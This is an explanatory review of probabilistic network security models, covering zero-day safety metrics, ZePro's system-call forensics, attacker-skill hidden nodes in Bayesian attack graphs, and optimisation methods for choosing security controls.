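Wang and colleagues illustrate the metric with two hosts and a firewall, none of which has a known vulnerability. The attacker wants full control of host 2, which the firewall protects from outside connections. The network looks secure in an ordinary attack graph. But both hosts run the same secure shell service, and outsiders can connect to it on host 1. With one unknown flaw in that service, an attacker could take over host 1 and then use it to attack host 2. If the administrator allows only certain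 addresses to use the service on host 1, the attacker needs two different flaws. The metric reflects the benefit of this restriction, which a graph of known flaws would not show.

Some of their other examples are less intuitive:

- An unnecessary remote-shell service leaves k at 4 if it has no known flaw, but a known flaw in it reduces k to 3.
- Adding a backup server can raise k from 2 to 3, leave it unchanged or lower it to 1, depending on where the server is and what the firewalls allow. For k to rise, the attacker's goal must be to control both the original server and the backup.
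- Moving a host with a flawed personal firewall behind a network firewall reduces k from 3 to 2, because the host gains a connection to another machine. Wang and colleagues state that k was also 2 before the move, but each of the attacks they list needs three unknown flaws.

### What the count leaves out

Computing the count k doesn't require estimating how common unknown flaws are, but k doesn't reflect how many ways an attacker can get in. Suppose a company has ten different internet-facing products and ten different internal ones, and an attacker needs an unknown flaw in any one of each, so k = 2. If each product has such a flaw with an illustrative probability of 0.05, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − 0.95^10)² = 0.16. In a network with a single route that requires one unknown flaw, the attacker succeeds with probability only 0.05, even though k is lower, at 1.

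The same problem affects decisions about diversity. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three web servers run the same software, and any one of them gives access to the next machine. They find that using three different products would not increase k. At the illustrative probability of 0.05 per product, it would make the first step easier, because the chance that the attacker has a flaw in at least one product would rise from 0.05 to 0.14. Using different products would still be worthwhile for a company whose main concern is losing all three servers at once.

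The metric doesn't count known exploits, so a route that uses only a known exploit with a 1% chance of success gives k = 0. It ranks this route as more dangerous than one that requires an unknown flaw, even if there is a 5% chance that the attacker has such a flaw. Analysts also can't use an uncertain alert to update the count. Wang and colleagues treat all unknown flaws as equally likely, and suggest adding weights or probabilities for different types, which would bring back the problem of choosing numbers.

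Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, but a program can check in polynomial time whether an attacker needs at least a fixed, small number of unknown flaws. This may be all an administrator wants to know. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues also object that the original metric assumes the analyst already has a complete attack graph.

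No value of k guarantees safety against every attacker. Wang and colleagues note that Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four different zero-day attacks to spread. They had not tested the metric on working networks because that would require both attack data and detailed descriptions of the networks attacked.

### Finding unknown attacks in system-call records

Leak probabilities and k describe attacks that might happen, whereas ZePro, a program by Sun and colleagues, is meant to find attacks that have already happened. It is based on the idea that an attacker rarely has an unknown flaw for every step. The known steps should trigger some alerts, and records of activity on the machines can show what connects them.

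ZePro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It turns them into a graph, with an arrow from a file to any process that reads it and from a process to any file it writes to. Connections between machines join their graphs. An attacker can hardly avoid leaving traces in the resulting graph, because even an exploit of an unknown flaw usually has to read, write or communicate.

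The graph would contain directed cycles if each file or process had only one node, so ZePro creates a new version of an object each time the object receives data. The versions also preserve the order of events, so if a process writes to one file and later reads an infected one, the graph has no path from the infected file to the first one.

Each version is a true-or-false variable, and its probability of infection depends on its previous version and on the source of the new data:

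| Previous version | Source of the data | Probability that the new version is infected |
|---|---|---|
| infected | either | 1 |
| clean | infected | 0.9 |
| clean | clean | 0.0001 |

The 0.0001 is a leak probability. Sun and colleagues enter alerts as evidence, allowing for false and missed alarms, and calculate the posterior probability of every node. They keep nodes with a probability of at least 0.8, along with any node that lies between two of these. The second rule helps because probabilities fall along a chain. If an infected file is the only evidence, the next three objects in the chain have probabilities of about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so the first rule alone would drop the third.

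For the test, Sun and colleagues built a small network resembling an online shop's. The attacker guessed a key to take over a secure shell server, used a badly configured file server to share a malicious file, and exploited a flaw on a workstation that installed the file. Real zero-day vulnerabilities are hard to obtain, so Sun and colleagues used known flaws and treated them as unknown. In the first experiment, for example, they pretended the date was 31 December 2008, before the workstation's flaw was published.

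In that experiment, three machines made 143,120 system calls in 40 minutes. After removing redundant versions, ZePro had a Bayesian network of 1,853 nodes. It identified a path of 77 objects, compared with 175 for the team's earlier program, which followed connections without calculating probabilities. The path ran through the file server even though no sensor had raised an alert there. It also included the memory location that the workstation exploit used, which would give an investigator a clue to the unknown flaw. In a second experiment, with a different flaw on the workstation, the two programs found paths of 61 and 60 objects.

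A false alert could badly distort ZePro's results when there was little other evidence. With only one other alert, the probability that one object was infected was 98% if the questionable alert was true and 30% if it was false. With all the other evidence included, it was about 81% in both cases. Reducing the infection rate from 0.9 to 0.5 also changed the probabilities considerably, so an analyst who chose a lower rate would need a lower threshold.

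Recording the system calls slowed the machines by 15% to 20%. The later analysis took about a minute and a half, mostly to trace the path. These figures are encouraging, but both experiments used variants of one scripted attack on one small network. ZePro would miss an attack in which every step used an unknown flaw and no sensor reacted. Sun and colleagues consider this very unlikely, though it is more likely with an attacker who has as many unknown flaws to use as the makers of Stuxnet had. An intruder with full control of a machine might also tamper with its records.

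### Social engineering

In a social engineering attack, the attacker tricks a person into helping, for example by sending an email with a malicious attachment. If each of N people falls for the email independently with probability c, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − c)^N.

If each of 200 people has an illustrative 2% chance of falling for the email, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^200, or 0.98. Training that halves the chance per person to 1% lowers this probability only to 0.87. To bring it below 0.1, the company would need to reduce the chance per person to less than about 1 in 1,900.

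The analyst also has to consider what access the attacker would gain from each person's mistake. If only five of the 200 employees have passwords for the file server, the chance that the attacker tricks at least one of those five is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 0.10. The graph should therefore have separate nodes for groups of staff with different access.

People who receive the same email don't respond independently. Suppose half of all malicious emails are convincing and fool each person with probability 0.04, and the other half fool nobody. The average probability of fooling a person is still 0.02, but the chance that an email fools at least one of 200 people is about 0.50, instead of the 0.98 it would be if they responded independently. The analyst can represent this dependence with a shared parent node for the quality of the email.

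Employees can also stop an attack by reporting it. If 2% of people fall for the email, 10% report it and the rest ignore it, the first person to react has a 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%, chance of falling for it. That is the attacker's chance of success if people read the email one at a time and the company blocks it as soon as someone reports it. In this example, prompt reporting reduces the risk far more than halving the number of people who fall for the email.

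Companies can estimate c by sending harmless test emails, so they can collect better data on phishing than on zero-day vulnerabilities. But the estimate depends on how convincing the test emails are, and a real attacker may write more persuasive ones. For other human mistakes, an analyst may have to rely on judgement, as Singhal and Ou did for careless web browsing. Wang and colleagues propose treating the use of an infected USB stick, one of the ways Stuxnet spread, as a user mistake that gives the attacker an initial privilege.

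### Stolen passwords and misconfigurations

A stolen password needs its own node, because an attacker who has it can log in without exploiting any flaw. The login is an AND node that requires the password and a connection to the login service. If the company also requires a code from an employee's phone, that code becomes another parent of the login node.

One password node may lead to many machines. If two servers share an administrator password that an attacker steals with an illustrative probability of 0.3, the attacker can enter both with probability 0.3. Treating the two logins as separate, independent nodes would understate this as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The password node may also need a parent representing breaches of outside websites, since employees sometimes reuse their passwords there. Changing the password alters these probabilities, but patching the servers doesn't. A monotonic model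 assumes that attackers never lose privileges, so it can represent a password change only with a new graph.

The main uncertainty about a misconfiguration, such as a shared folder that anyone can alter, is often whether it exists. Attackers who find one may need no special skill to use it. If a scanner or an administrator has confirmed the misconfiguration, the analyst can add it to the graph as an ordinary fact. Sun and colleagues suggest treating a misconfiguration that scanners miss as a special kind of unknown vulnerability, as they did with the file server in their test.

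A company can measure its misconfigurations more easily than its unknown software flaws. If an audit of 200 randomly chosen folders finds that 12 have the wrong permissions, 0.06 is a reasonable estimate of the probability that a similar, unchecked folder has them too. The folders may not be independent, though, because an administrator who copies one faulty template can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

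### Insiders

An insider starts with privileges that an outside attacker would have to gain. Wang and colleagues represent this by adding those privileges to the attacker's starting conditions. Their model has no probabilities, so the analyst must assume either that a host has a malicious insider or that it doesn't. Assuming one on every host is cautious, but it gives k = 0 for any network, so k can't help the analyst choose between defences. Wang and colleagues suggest considering how people use each machine, since an attacker is less likely to start with access to a well-guarded server than to a desktop shared by inexperienced users.

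A Bayesian attack graph can represent access and intent as separate nodes. The access node is true if a person can use the database, and the intent node is true if that person is willing to steal from it. The theft is an AND node that requires both. Suppose three administrators have access, each has a 0.005 chance of attempting a theft during a year, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Each administrator then has a 0.0045 chance of stealing successfully, and the chance of at least one successful theft is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)³, or about 0.013. If the company withdraws access from two of the administrators, the chance falls to 0.0045.

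Requiring two administrators to approve every copy appears to reduce the risk much further. If their intentions are independent, the chance that a given pair are both willing is only 0.005² = 0.000025. But one may recruit the other, or an outsider may bribe both, so the true probability could be far higher. The same uncertainty applies to any organisation that relies on two-person approval, including an AI developer protecting its model weights.

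The company's own records provide little help with estimating the intent node's probability. If three administrators have each worked for ten years without stealing anything, a statistician could conclude from those 30 person-years, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of theft is below about 0.1 per person per year, 20 times the illustrative value. Combining records from many companies would narrow the range but would still leave out thefts that nobody discovered. Muñoz-González and colleagues observe that insiders and social engineering present the same difficulty as zero-day vulnerabilities, because the node is easy to add but its probability is hard to estimate.

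Another objection is that this treats intent as a random fault, even though people change their plans in response to a company's defences. Suppose a dishonest employee could copy either the live database or a backup disk, and the analyst gives each choice a probability of 0.5. If the company locks down the database, a model with fixed probabilities shows the risk falling by half. But the employee may take the backup instead, in which case the risk doesn't fall at all. Better monitoring might persuade the employee not to try, and fixed probabilities wouldn't capture that benefit either.

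The probability of intent can still reasonably express the analyst's uncertainty about a person. The objection matters most when the analyst uses the graph to compare defences. The analyst should then assume that a willing insider will choose the best route still available, and check whether the preferred defence remains the best if changing the defences also changes the probability of intent.

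## What if success at one step makes success at the next more likely?

Most Bayesian attack graphs assume that once an attacker has met an exploit's preconditions, the exploit's chance of working doesn't depend on earlier successes and failures. The assumption fails mainly for two reasons. The same attacker makes every attempt, so an attacker who got through the first step is probably more skilled than average. Many machines also run the same software, so an exploit that worked on one will probably work on the others. An analyst can account for both by adding hidden parent nodes, which represent causes that affect several exploits but aren't observed directly.

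Frigault and Wang (2008), in *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*, objected that researchers usually treated the scores of individual vulnerabilities as independent. Frigault (2010), in a thesis with the same title, interprets an exploit's probability as the fraction of attackers who can and will carry it out. Independence is hard to believe under that interpretation. If 30% of attackers can break into a web server and 30% can break into a database, the first group is probably better than other attackers at breaking into the database.

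### One skilled attacker in five

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of attackers are skilled and succeed at each exploit with probability 0.9, while the other 80% succeed with probability 0.15. The average success probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, which an ordinary Bayesian attack graph would use for every exploit.

The analyst represents the two groups by adding a hidden node K, which is true if the attacker is skilled, and drawing an arrow from K to every node that an exploit can make true. The calculation is then the same as for a shared step in the graph, except that K affects every exploit.

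An attacker who needs three exploits in a row succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ = 0.149. Multiplying the average probabilities gives 0.3³ = 0.027. If the attacker instead has three alternative routes of one exploit each, at least one works with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.1³ + 0.8 × 0.85³) = 0.51, whereas assuming independence gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.

The hidden node also changes what defenders should conclude from a successful exploit. By Bayes' theorem, an attacker who has succeeded once is skilled with probability 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. The chance of success at the next step is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6, twice the average. It is 0.83 after two successes and 0.17 after a failed first attempt. The attacker's skill stays the same throughout, so these probabilities change only because the defenders have learned more about who is attacking.

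Shared skill makes exploits tend to succeed or fail together. This makes an attacker more likely to complete a long chain, where every step must succeed. It also makes alternative routes less useful, because an attacker who has failed on one route is probably unskilled and will probably fail on the others. A model that leaves out shared skill therefore understates the risk from long chains and overstates how much extra routes help the attacker. The error for chains grows quickly with length. In this example, ten steps in a row succeed with probability 0.07, about 12,000 times the probability if the steps were independent.

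Real networks contain both chains of steps and alternative routes. With three separate routes of three steps each, the attacker reaches the target with probability 0.20, compared with 0.08 if the steps were independent. Closing two of the routes lowers the true probability to 0.15, a fall of about a quarter, whereas the independent model predicts a fall of about two-thirds.

These errors can reverse if attackers specialise. Suppose half of all attackers succeed with probability 0.9 at attacking web servers and 0.1 at tricking staff, and the other half have the opposite strengths. The average probability of success at each task is 0.5, but an attacker who needs both succeeds with probability 0.09 instead of 0.25. A single node for skill can't represent this.

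### The same flaw on many machines

To model a flaw shared by several machines, the graph needs a hidden node that affects only the machines running the flawed software. Suppose an attacker has a working exploit for a file-sharing program with probability 0.5, and a working exploit succeeds on each machine with probability 0.8 (illustrative numbers). Each machine, considered alone, is compromised with probability 0.4. If the attacker must compromise three such machines in a row, the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.26, compared with 0.4³ = 0.06 under independence. If the attacker can reach all three directly, the probability of compromising at least one is 0.50, compared with 0.78 under independence.

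The previous section used one node per product for unknown flaws, but known flaws need one too. An analyst may know that a flaw exists without knowing whether the attacker's exploit works on the installed version, and that uncertainty applies to every copy of the product. A confirmed break-in on one machine raises the probability of a break-in on the next from 0.4 to 0.8, while a failed attempt lowers it to 0.13.

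Matthews and colleagues go further and model a company's workstations as a single host, assuming they are all set up and patched alike. This treats the flaw as completely shared, so an attacker who can take one workstation can take them all. They acknowledge that the assumption will not suit every organisation. Some workstations may have missed an update or run different protective software, and the 0.8 in the example allows for such differences.

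### Experience gained during an attack

The hidden nodes described so far represent abilities and tools that the attacker had from the start, but attackers can also improve as they go. *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, by Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, uses the two-host network described earlier, in which an attacker abuses a host's file transfer service to make it trust another machine. An attacker who has done this to host 1 should find it slightly easier on host 2. An ordinary arrow between the two attempts would be wrong, because the first is not a direct precondition of the second. The paper therefore adds a separate relation through which one exploit can change the difficulty of another.

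Frigault puts the same effect into the conditional probability tables. In one example, the attacker needs two exploits with probabilities of 0.3 each and then a final one with probability 0.4, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. If success at the first exploit raises the probability of the second to 0.5, the result is 0.06. If either of the first two exploits is enough, the result is 0.204 with or without the increase, because an attacker who succeeds at the first exploit no longer needs the second.

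In the mixed-attacker example, by contrast, shared skill lowered the chance that at least one alternative would work. The two models differ in what happens after a failure. Frigault raises the second exploit's probability to 0.5 if the first succeeds but leaves it at 0.3 if the first fails, so its average probability rises to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36. In the mixed-attacker example, the probability falls after a failure, which keeps the average at 0.3. An analyst who estimates 0.3 from all past attempts, including those by attackers who had already succeeded elsewhere, should lower that starting value before adding an increase for experience, because otherwise the experience is counted twice.

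In another of Frigault's examples, the attacker exploits A or B, then C, then D. Experience with A doubles the chance of success at D from 0.4 to 0.8, which raises the probability of reaching the goal from 0.0816 to 0.1296. This increase is proportionally smaller than the one at D because some attackers enter through B and gain no useful experience.

The size of the increase is hard to justify. Frigault suggests adjusting the CVSS metrics for access, complexity and authentication. If an earlier exploit on the same host met a metric's requirement, that metric becomes 1. If it met only part of the requirement, the analyst multiplies the metric by a number they choose.

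In *Aggregating CVSS Base Scores for Semantics-Rich Network Security Metrics* (2012), Cheng, Wang and colleagues tried to make the adjustment less arbitrary. In their example, an attacker exploits a remote-login flaw on a Unix server (base score 7.6) and then a flaw on a Windows workstation (6.8) that requires access to the local network. Dividing each score by ten and multiplying the results gives 0.52. An analyst who decides that the first success makes the second easier might raise 0.68 to 0.8, which gives 0.61, but nothing supports the choice of 0.8. Because the captured server already gives the attacker access to the local network, Cheng and colleagues instead change the workstation flaw's access vector from "adjacent network" to "network". This raises its score to 7.6 and gives a result of 0.58.

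This is easier to defend than a guess, but an analyst doesn't need the correction if the probability already leaves out the access vector, as it does under some of the rules described earlier. The correction also doesn't account for the possibility that whoever broke into the server is unusually skilled.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks with random scores and randomly chosen pairs of dependent vulnerabilities. Its results were close to the percentage of simulated attackers who reached their goals, while Frigault's method almost always gave results that were too low. The test does not show how strongly real exploits depend on one another.

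### Attacker profiles

An analyst can also describe the attackers directly. Dantu, Kolan and Cangussu (2009), in *Network risk management using attacker profiling*, hypothesise that an attacker's sequence of actions depends on characteristics such as skill, tenacity and financial means, and they use behaviour-based attack graphs to estimate the risk to important machines. Janse van Rensburg, Nurse and Goldsmith (2016), in *Attacker-Parametrised Attack Graphs*, report that Dantu and colleagues drew up three profiles from a survey, and object that real attackers may not match any profile on a short list.

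Their alternative is to list capabilities, such as physical access or possession of a certain hacking tool, and create a profile for every combination. Each arrow in the attack graph has a condition, such as requiring physical access. For each profile, the program deletes the arrows whose conditions the profile does not meet. Each capability is a hidden variable that is either present or absent.

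They illustrate the method with five capabilities. An attacker has each one with probability 1/2, independently of the others. One path to the goal has three steps that need three different capabilities, so an attacker can complete it with probability 1/8. Another has five steps that all need the same capability, so an attacker can complete it with probability 1/2. If every step were independent, the five-step path would have a probability of only 1/32, and an attacker would seem less likely to complete it than the three-step path.

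The profiles also change which repair looks best. An attacker with every capability has six paths to the goal, but the average over all 32 profiles is 1.19, and about 44% of attackers have no path. Removing one particular arrow leaves the best-equipped attacker with two paths, fewer than any other single removal would, but lowers the average only to 0.75. Removing a different arrow, on the path that needs a single capability, lowers the average to 0.44.

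The number of profiles doubles with each added capability, so twenty capabilities would produce about a million. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues also say it is not yet clear how best to choose which capabilities to list. Their example treats the capabilities as independent, although an attacker who can afford one expensive tool can probably afford others.

Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler profile, in which each attacker has one level of skill. They convert the CVSS exploitability metrics into a skill score from 1 to 10 for each exploit. The skill required for a route is the highest score on it, and the skill required to reach a target is that of the easiest route. In one example, a four-step route has scores of 1, 1.21, 1 and 1.59, and the only other route requires 3.49, so an attacker with a skill of 1.59 can reach the target. If 30% of attackers were at least that skilled, 30%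 could complete the route, however many easier steps it contained. The scale is still an assumption, because CVSS metrics do not measure how many attackers can use an exploit.

### The cost of a hidden node

A node for the attacker's skill connects to nearly every other node, so it creates loops throughout the graph. Splitting the skill node into copies, as Muñoz-González and colleagues do with the starting node, would let the same attacker be skilled on one route and unskilled on another, which brings back the independence assumption.

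One such node adds a modest amount of computation to exact methods. The analyst can add K to every cluster of a junction tree, which at most doubles the size of each table if there are two types of attacker. Ten hidden nodes that each affect the whole graph could make each table 2^10 = 1,024 times as large. Nodes for individual products usually add less computation, because each affects only some of the machines.

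Loopy belief propagation is a poor choice here because, without evidence, it would return 0.027 for the three-step chain even with K in the graph. Monte Carlo sampling avoids this error by drawing the attacker's type at the start of each run and using that type's probabilities for all the exploits.

The shortage of data is a harder problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues noted in 2016 that CVSS scores ignore attackers' skills, knowledge and tools. Even perfect records of how often each exploit succeeds would not be enough, because very different mixtures of attackers can produce the same average. In each row of this table, the average probability per exploit is 0.3:

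| Illustrative mixture of attackers | Three steps in a row | At least one of three routes | Next step after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed with probability 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Half succeed with 0.5, half with 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 20% succeed with 0.9, the rest with 0.15 | 0.149 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 30% always succeed, the rest never do | 0.300 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

To tell these mixtures apart, researchers need records of several attempts by the same attacker, such as a team of penetration testers or an AI system on a practice network. Based on the last column, they could measure how much more often attackers succeed at a second exploit after succeeding at a first. They would still have to separate the effect of skill from that of experience.

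A rough estimate of the mixture of attackers may be better than ignoring it. If only 10% of attackers were skilled instead of 20%, and the two success rates stayed the same, the chance of completing the three-step chain would be 0.076 instead of 0.149. Halving the share of skilled attackers therefore roughly halves the answer, while ignoring the mixture changes it by a factor of more than five.

### Solving the graph once for each type of attacker

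The analyst can leave the skill node out of the graph and solve the graph separately for each type of attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest something similar in their 2016 paper, with a different set of exploit probabilities for each attacker model. The overall probability for a node X is then

P(X) = Σ P(type) × P(X | type).

Solving the graph separately for each attacker type and averaging the results by the share of each type gives the same answer as the hidden node. In the three-step chain, the probability of compromise is 0.729 for skilled attackers and 0.003 for the rest, and weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.149. Each graph keeps its original structure, so an exact method needs no larger tables, and computation time grows in proportion to the number of types. Loopy belief propagation also becomes usable again, because the attacker's type is fixed in each run and no longer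 creates loops.

The separate probabilities are often more useful than the average, since no attacker in the example has the average 15% chance of completing the chain. A company that mainly fears skilled attackers should plan for a 73% chance, and it can do so without estimating how common they are.

When an alert arrives, the analyst has to update the weights as well as the graphs. If investigators confirm that the attacker has completed the first step, the chance of completing the other two is 0.9² = 0.81 for a skilled attacker and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the rest. The first success also raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 0.2 to 0.6, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.0225 = 0.495. Using the original weights would incorrectly give 0.18. In general, the new weight for each type is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability of the evidence under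 that type. Muñoz-González and colleagues propose selecting the parameters that match the attacker model, which is reasonable when investigators know the attacker's type. If they don't, choosing one type too early discards the uncertainty that the weights represent.

Separate graphs work less well for shared flaws, because twenty products that each may or may not have a working exploit produce about a million combinations, too many to solve one at a time. A practical compromise is to solve the graph once for each of a few attacker types and keep the nodes for shared software in the graph. The probability that a working exploit exists can then differ between types, since a skilled group is more likely to have one.

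## How are security controls chosen with such a model?

A security control is a measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, such as a patch, a firewall rule or the removal of an unneeded service. In a Bayesian attack graph, each control has a cost and changes the conditional probability table of at least one node. The analyst recalculates the graph with different sets of controls and looks for the set that reduces expected loss the most within the budget. Judging controls one at a time can mislead because the benefit of each depends on which others are in place, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about a trillion for forty possible controls.

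### Controls as nodes

Poolsappasit and colleagues add a node for each control, with an arrow to every node whose table the control changes directly. The control node is true if the administrator adopts the control and false otherwise, so its probability is always 1 or 0. In the file transfer example, disconnecting the server from the internet sets the probability of the remote attacker, D, to 0. This control has an arrow only to D, but the probabilities of B, C and A also fall to 0 as a result.

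Another control, local access control, changes the table for A, full control of the server:

| B | C | Probability of A without the control | Probability of A with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 0.50 |
| true | false | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| false | true | 1 | 0.75 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 |

The control lowers the prior marginal probability of A from 0.606 to

0.4165 × 0.50 + 0.1785 × 0.65 + 0.0735 × 0.75 = 0.379.

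The entries in the last column are the administrator's subjective judgement, and these are hard to defend because they make an attacker who has exploited both flaws less likely to succeed than one who has exploited either flaw alone. If the control left the success probability of the exploit from B at 0.65 and lowered C's to 0.75, the noisy-OR rule would give 0.9125 in the top row. The probability of A would then fall only to 0.551.

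### Expected gain and loss

To compare controls with different effects, Poolsappasit and colleagues give each node j a value:

Vⱼ = [1 − P(Sⱼ)] × Gⱼ − P(Sⱼ) × Lⱼ.

The expected value of a node is Vⱼ = Gⱼ − P(Sⱼ) × (Gⱼ + Lⱼ), where P(Sⱼ) is the probability that the node is compromised, Gⱼ is what the organisation gains if it is not compromised, and Lⱼ is what the organisation loses if it is. The benefit of a control at a node is therefore the fall in P(Sⱼ) multiplied by Gⱼ + Lⱼ. The attacker's starting points have value 0, and the expected value of the whole network, LG, is the sum of Vⱼ over all nodes.

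If node A has an illustrative gain of 100 and loss of 500, local access control is worth 600 × (0.606 − 0.379) = 136 under the published table. With the noisy-OR entry in the top row, it is worth 33. At a price of 100, the administrator should therefore buy it only if the published table is right.

Poolsappasit and colleagues then solve two problems. One is to find the plan, meaning the set of controls, that maximises

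α × LG − β × total cost of the controls,

where the weights α and β add up to 1. The other is to find every plan that is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan is better on cost or expected value without being worse on the other.

The weighted version can miss good plans. For example, a company might have three options: doing nothing, a plan that costs 50 and adds 80 to the expected value, and a plan that costs 100 and adds 200. With a budget of 60, it should choose the middle plan. But no weights make that plan the best, because whenever it scores higher than doing nothing, the expensive plan scores higher still.

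### An experiment with 13 controls

Poolsappasit and colleagues tested both versions on their network of eight hosts. They identified 13 possible controls, which can be combined into 2^13 = 8,192 plans. They used hypothetical costs, gains and losses but tried to reflect the relative importance of different services. With no controls, the expected value was 622 units. After two attack incidents on the mail server, it fell to −398.

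They first measured what each control would add on its own, before any incident. The table shows seven of the controls, in their order of net benefit (the increase minus the cost):

| Control | Cost | Increase in expected value | Increase per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the secure shell software | 63 | 786 | 12.5 |
| Apply a Microsoft workaround | 14 | 580 | 41.5 |
| Filter external traffic | 70 | 587 | 8.4 |
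| Limit access to the DNS server | 53 | 379 | 7.1 |
| Disable port scans | 11 | 253 | 23.0 |
| Disable WebDAV, a file-editing service | 250 | 474 | 1.9 |
| Apply the MS09-004 workaround | 31 | 239 | 7.7 |

With a budget of 200, an administrator who works down the list can afford exactly the first four controls, which raise the expected value to 2,674. If the administrator replaces the limit on DNS access with the port scan ban and the MS09-004 workaround, the resulting set costs 189 and raises the expected value to 2,809.

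Poolsappasit and colleagues use this result to argue against choosing controls by rank, but it mainly counts against this particular ranking, which doesn't account for how much of the budget each control uses. Ranking by the last column of the table selects the better plan.

The results for pairs of controls are stronger evidence against any simple ranking. The separate benefits of disabling port scans and filtering external traffic sum to about 840 units, but the two controls together add only 729. The separate benefits of installing a firewall and applying the Microsoft workaround also sum to about 840, but together these controls add 1,114.

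Controls on alternative routes tend to reinforce each other, because each one alone leaves the attacker another way in. In the four-node example, patching the file transfer program closes the route through B and lowers the probability of A by 0.116. Patching the secure shell service closes the route through C and lowers it by 0.219. Doing both lowers it by the full 0.606, far more than the two separate reductions combined (0.335).

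Controls on the same route tend to overlap. A filter that halves the chance of a remote attack would lower the probability of A by 0.303 on its own. With the secure shell patch as well, the total reduction is 0.413, less than the 0.522 obtained by adding their separate reductions, because both controls stop some of the same attackers.

### The genetic algorithm

Poolsappasit and colleagues searched for the best plans with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It represents each plan as a string of 13 zeros and ones and starts with 100 random plans. In each of 50 generations, it selects 50 plans, favouring the better ones, and creates 50 new plans by joining parts of the selected strings and occasionally flipping a digit. For the weighted problem, it selects plans by repeatedly drawing two at random and keeping the one with the higher score. For the trade-off problem,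 it first selects the plans that no other plan in the population beats.

Different weights produced very different plans, and equal weights did not necessarily balance cost against expected value. One run on the trade-off problem found every plan from the weighted runs and several more, with costs between 200 and 700.

Five runs from different starting populations reached the same solutions, but a genetic algorithm does not guarantee the best plan. Checking all 8,192 plans would guarantee it, whereas this algorithm creates at most about 2,600, which saves roughly two-thirds of the work. The saving would matter much more with 40 controls.

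After the two incidents, the best plans resembled earlier plans of similar cost. The three plans that Poolsappasit and colleagues highlight no longer include disabling port scans, probably because one of the incidents was a port scan.

An analyst comparing controls after an incident must not apply a new control to the past. If an attacker already has full control of the file transfer server, setting the probability of C to 0 to represent a new patch would make B certain, even though the attacker may have used C before the patch existed. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids this error.

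### Defending against the attacker's best route

Other methods give up the noisy-OR rule to make optimisation faster or more reliable. In *Security Optimization of Dynamic Networks with Probabilistic Graph Modeling and Linear Programming*, Almohri, Watson and colleagues (2015) assume that an attacker with several ways to gain a privilege picks one of them. Their program finds the choices that give the attacker the highest chance of reaching the target, then finds where to place a security product to reduce that chance the most. The resulting probability is that of the attacker's best route succeeding, which in the four-node example would be 0.7 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.49 instead of 0.606.

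The equations multiply unknown quantities together, so ordinary linear programming can't solve them. Almohri and colleagues use sequential linear programming, which replaces each equation with a straight-line approximation near the current guess. The method solves the simplified problem, moves the guess a limited distance towards that solution, and repeats. It took at most 20 rounds in their experiments. In general, the method can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

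A test of the method used the network of a working company. The attack graph had 483 nodes and 206 possible places for an intrusion prevention system, a product that blocks suspicious traffic. The product was assumed to multiply the attacker's chance of success at the protected step by 0.3. Without it, the attacker could run code on the database server with probability 0.174. Installing it on one of the application servers lowered this to 0.052, slightly better than the 0.055 from installing it on the database server itself. All the analyses finished within several seconds.

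Adding two mobile devices enlarged the graph to 549 nodes and raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.174 to 0.265. The best location for the product was now the database server, where it reportedly lowered that chance to 0.052. This figure looks too low, because multiplying one step's probability by 0.3 can't reduce the best route's probability below 0.3 × 0.265, or about 0.080. Either the product affected more than one step or the program missed a better route for the attacker.

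### Integer programming

A later method avoids multiplication by taking logarithms. Give each arrow a length of −log p, where p is its success probability, so that the attacker's most likely route becomes the shortest one. A control lengthens the arrows it protects, and the defender's task is to make the shortest route as long as possible within the budget:

maximise d(target), subject to

d(start) = 0,

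d(v) ≤ d(u) + length(u, v) + Σ x_c × r_c(u, v) for every arrow from u to v,

Σ x_c × cost_c ≤ budget.

Here x_c is 1 if the defender adopts control c and 0 if not, and r_c(u, v) is the length that the control adds to the arrow. The constraints prevent d(v) from exceeding the length of the shortest route to v, so the defender's problem already includes the attacker's best response. This is a mixed-integer linear programme, and standard software can solve it and prove that no better plan exists.

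Malacaria and Zhang (2026) report in *Structured but Fragile* that this approach, developed by Khouzani and colleagues, typically finds the optimal plan for a 20,000-node graph in under four minutes. A junction tree can handle only much smaller random graphs, partly because calculating the probability that at least one route works is much harder than finding the best route.

*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Malacaria and colleagues, 2022) presents CySecTool, a tool that implements the method. In the paper's small example, the attacker is certain to succeed without any controls, and the defender can afford two of four. Any control used alone leaves the attacker a route that is certain to work, so evaluating the controls one at a time would show no benefit from any of them. Adopting c2 and c3 lowers the attacker's best chance to 0.2, while adopting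 c3 and c4 leaves it at 1, even though c2 and c4 are equally effective on the arrows they protect.

Buczkowski and colleagues also modelled an industrial control system. Engineers supplied the attack paths because scanning such systems can disrupt machinery. The tool calculated the best plans for all possible budgets in 10 to 18 seconds on ordinary computers. It records indirect costs, such as downtime and inconvenience, separately from the price of a control.

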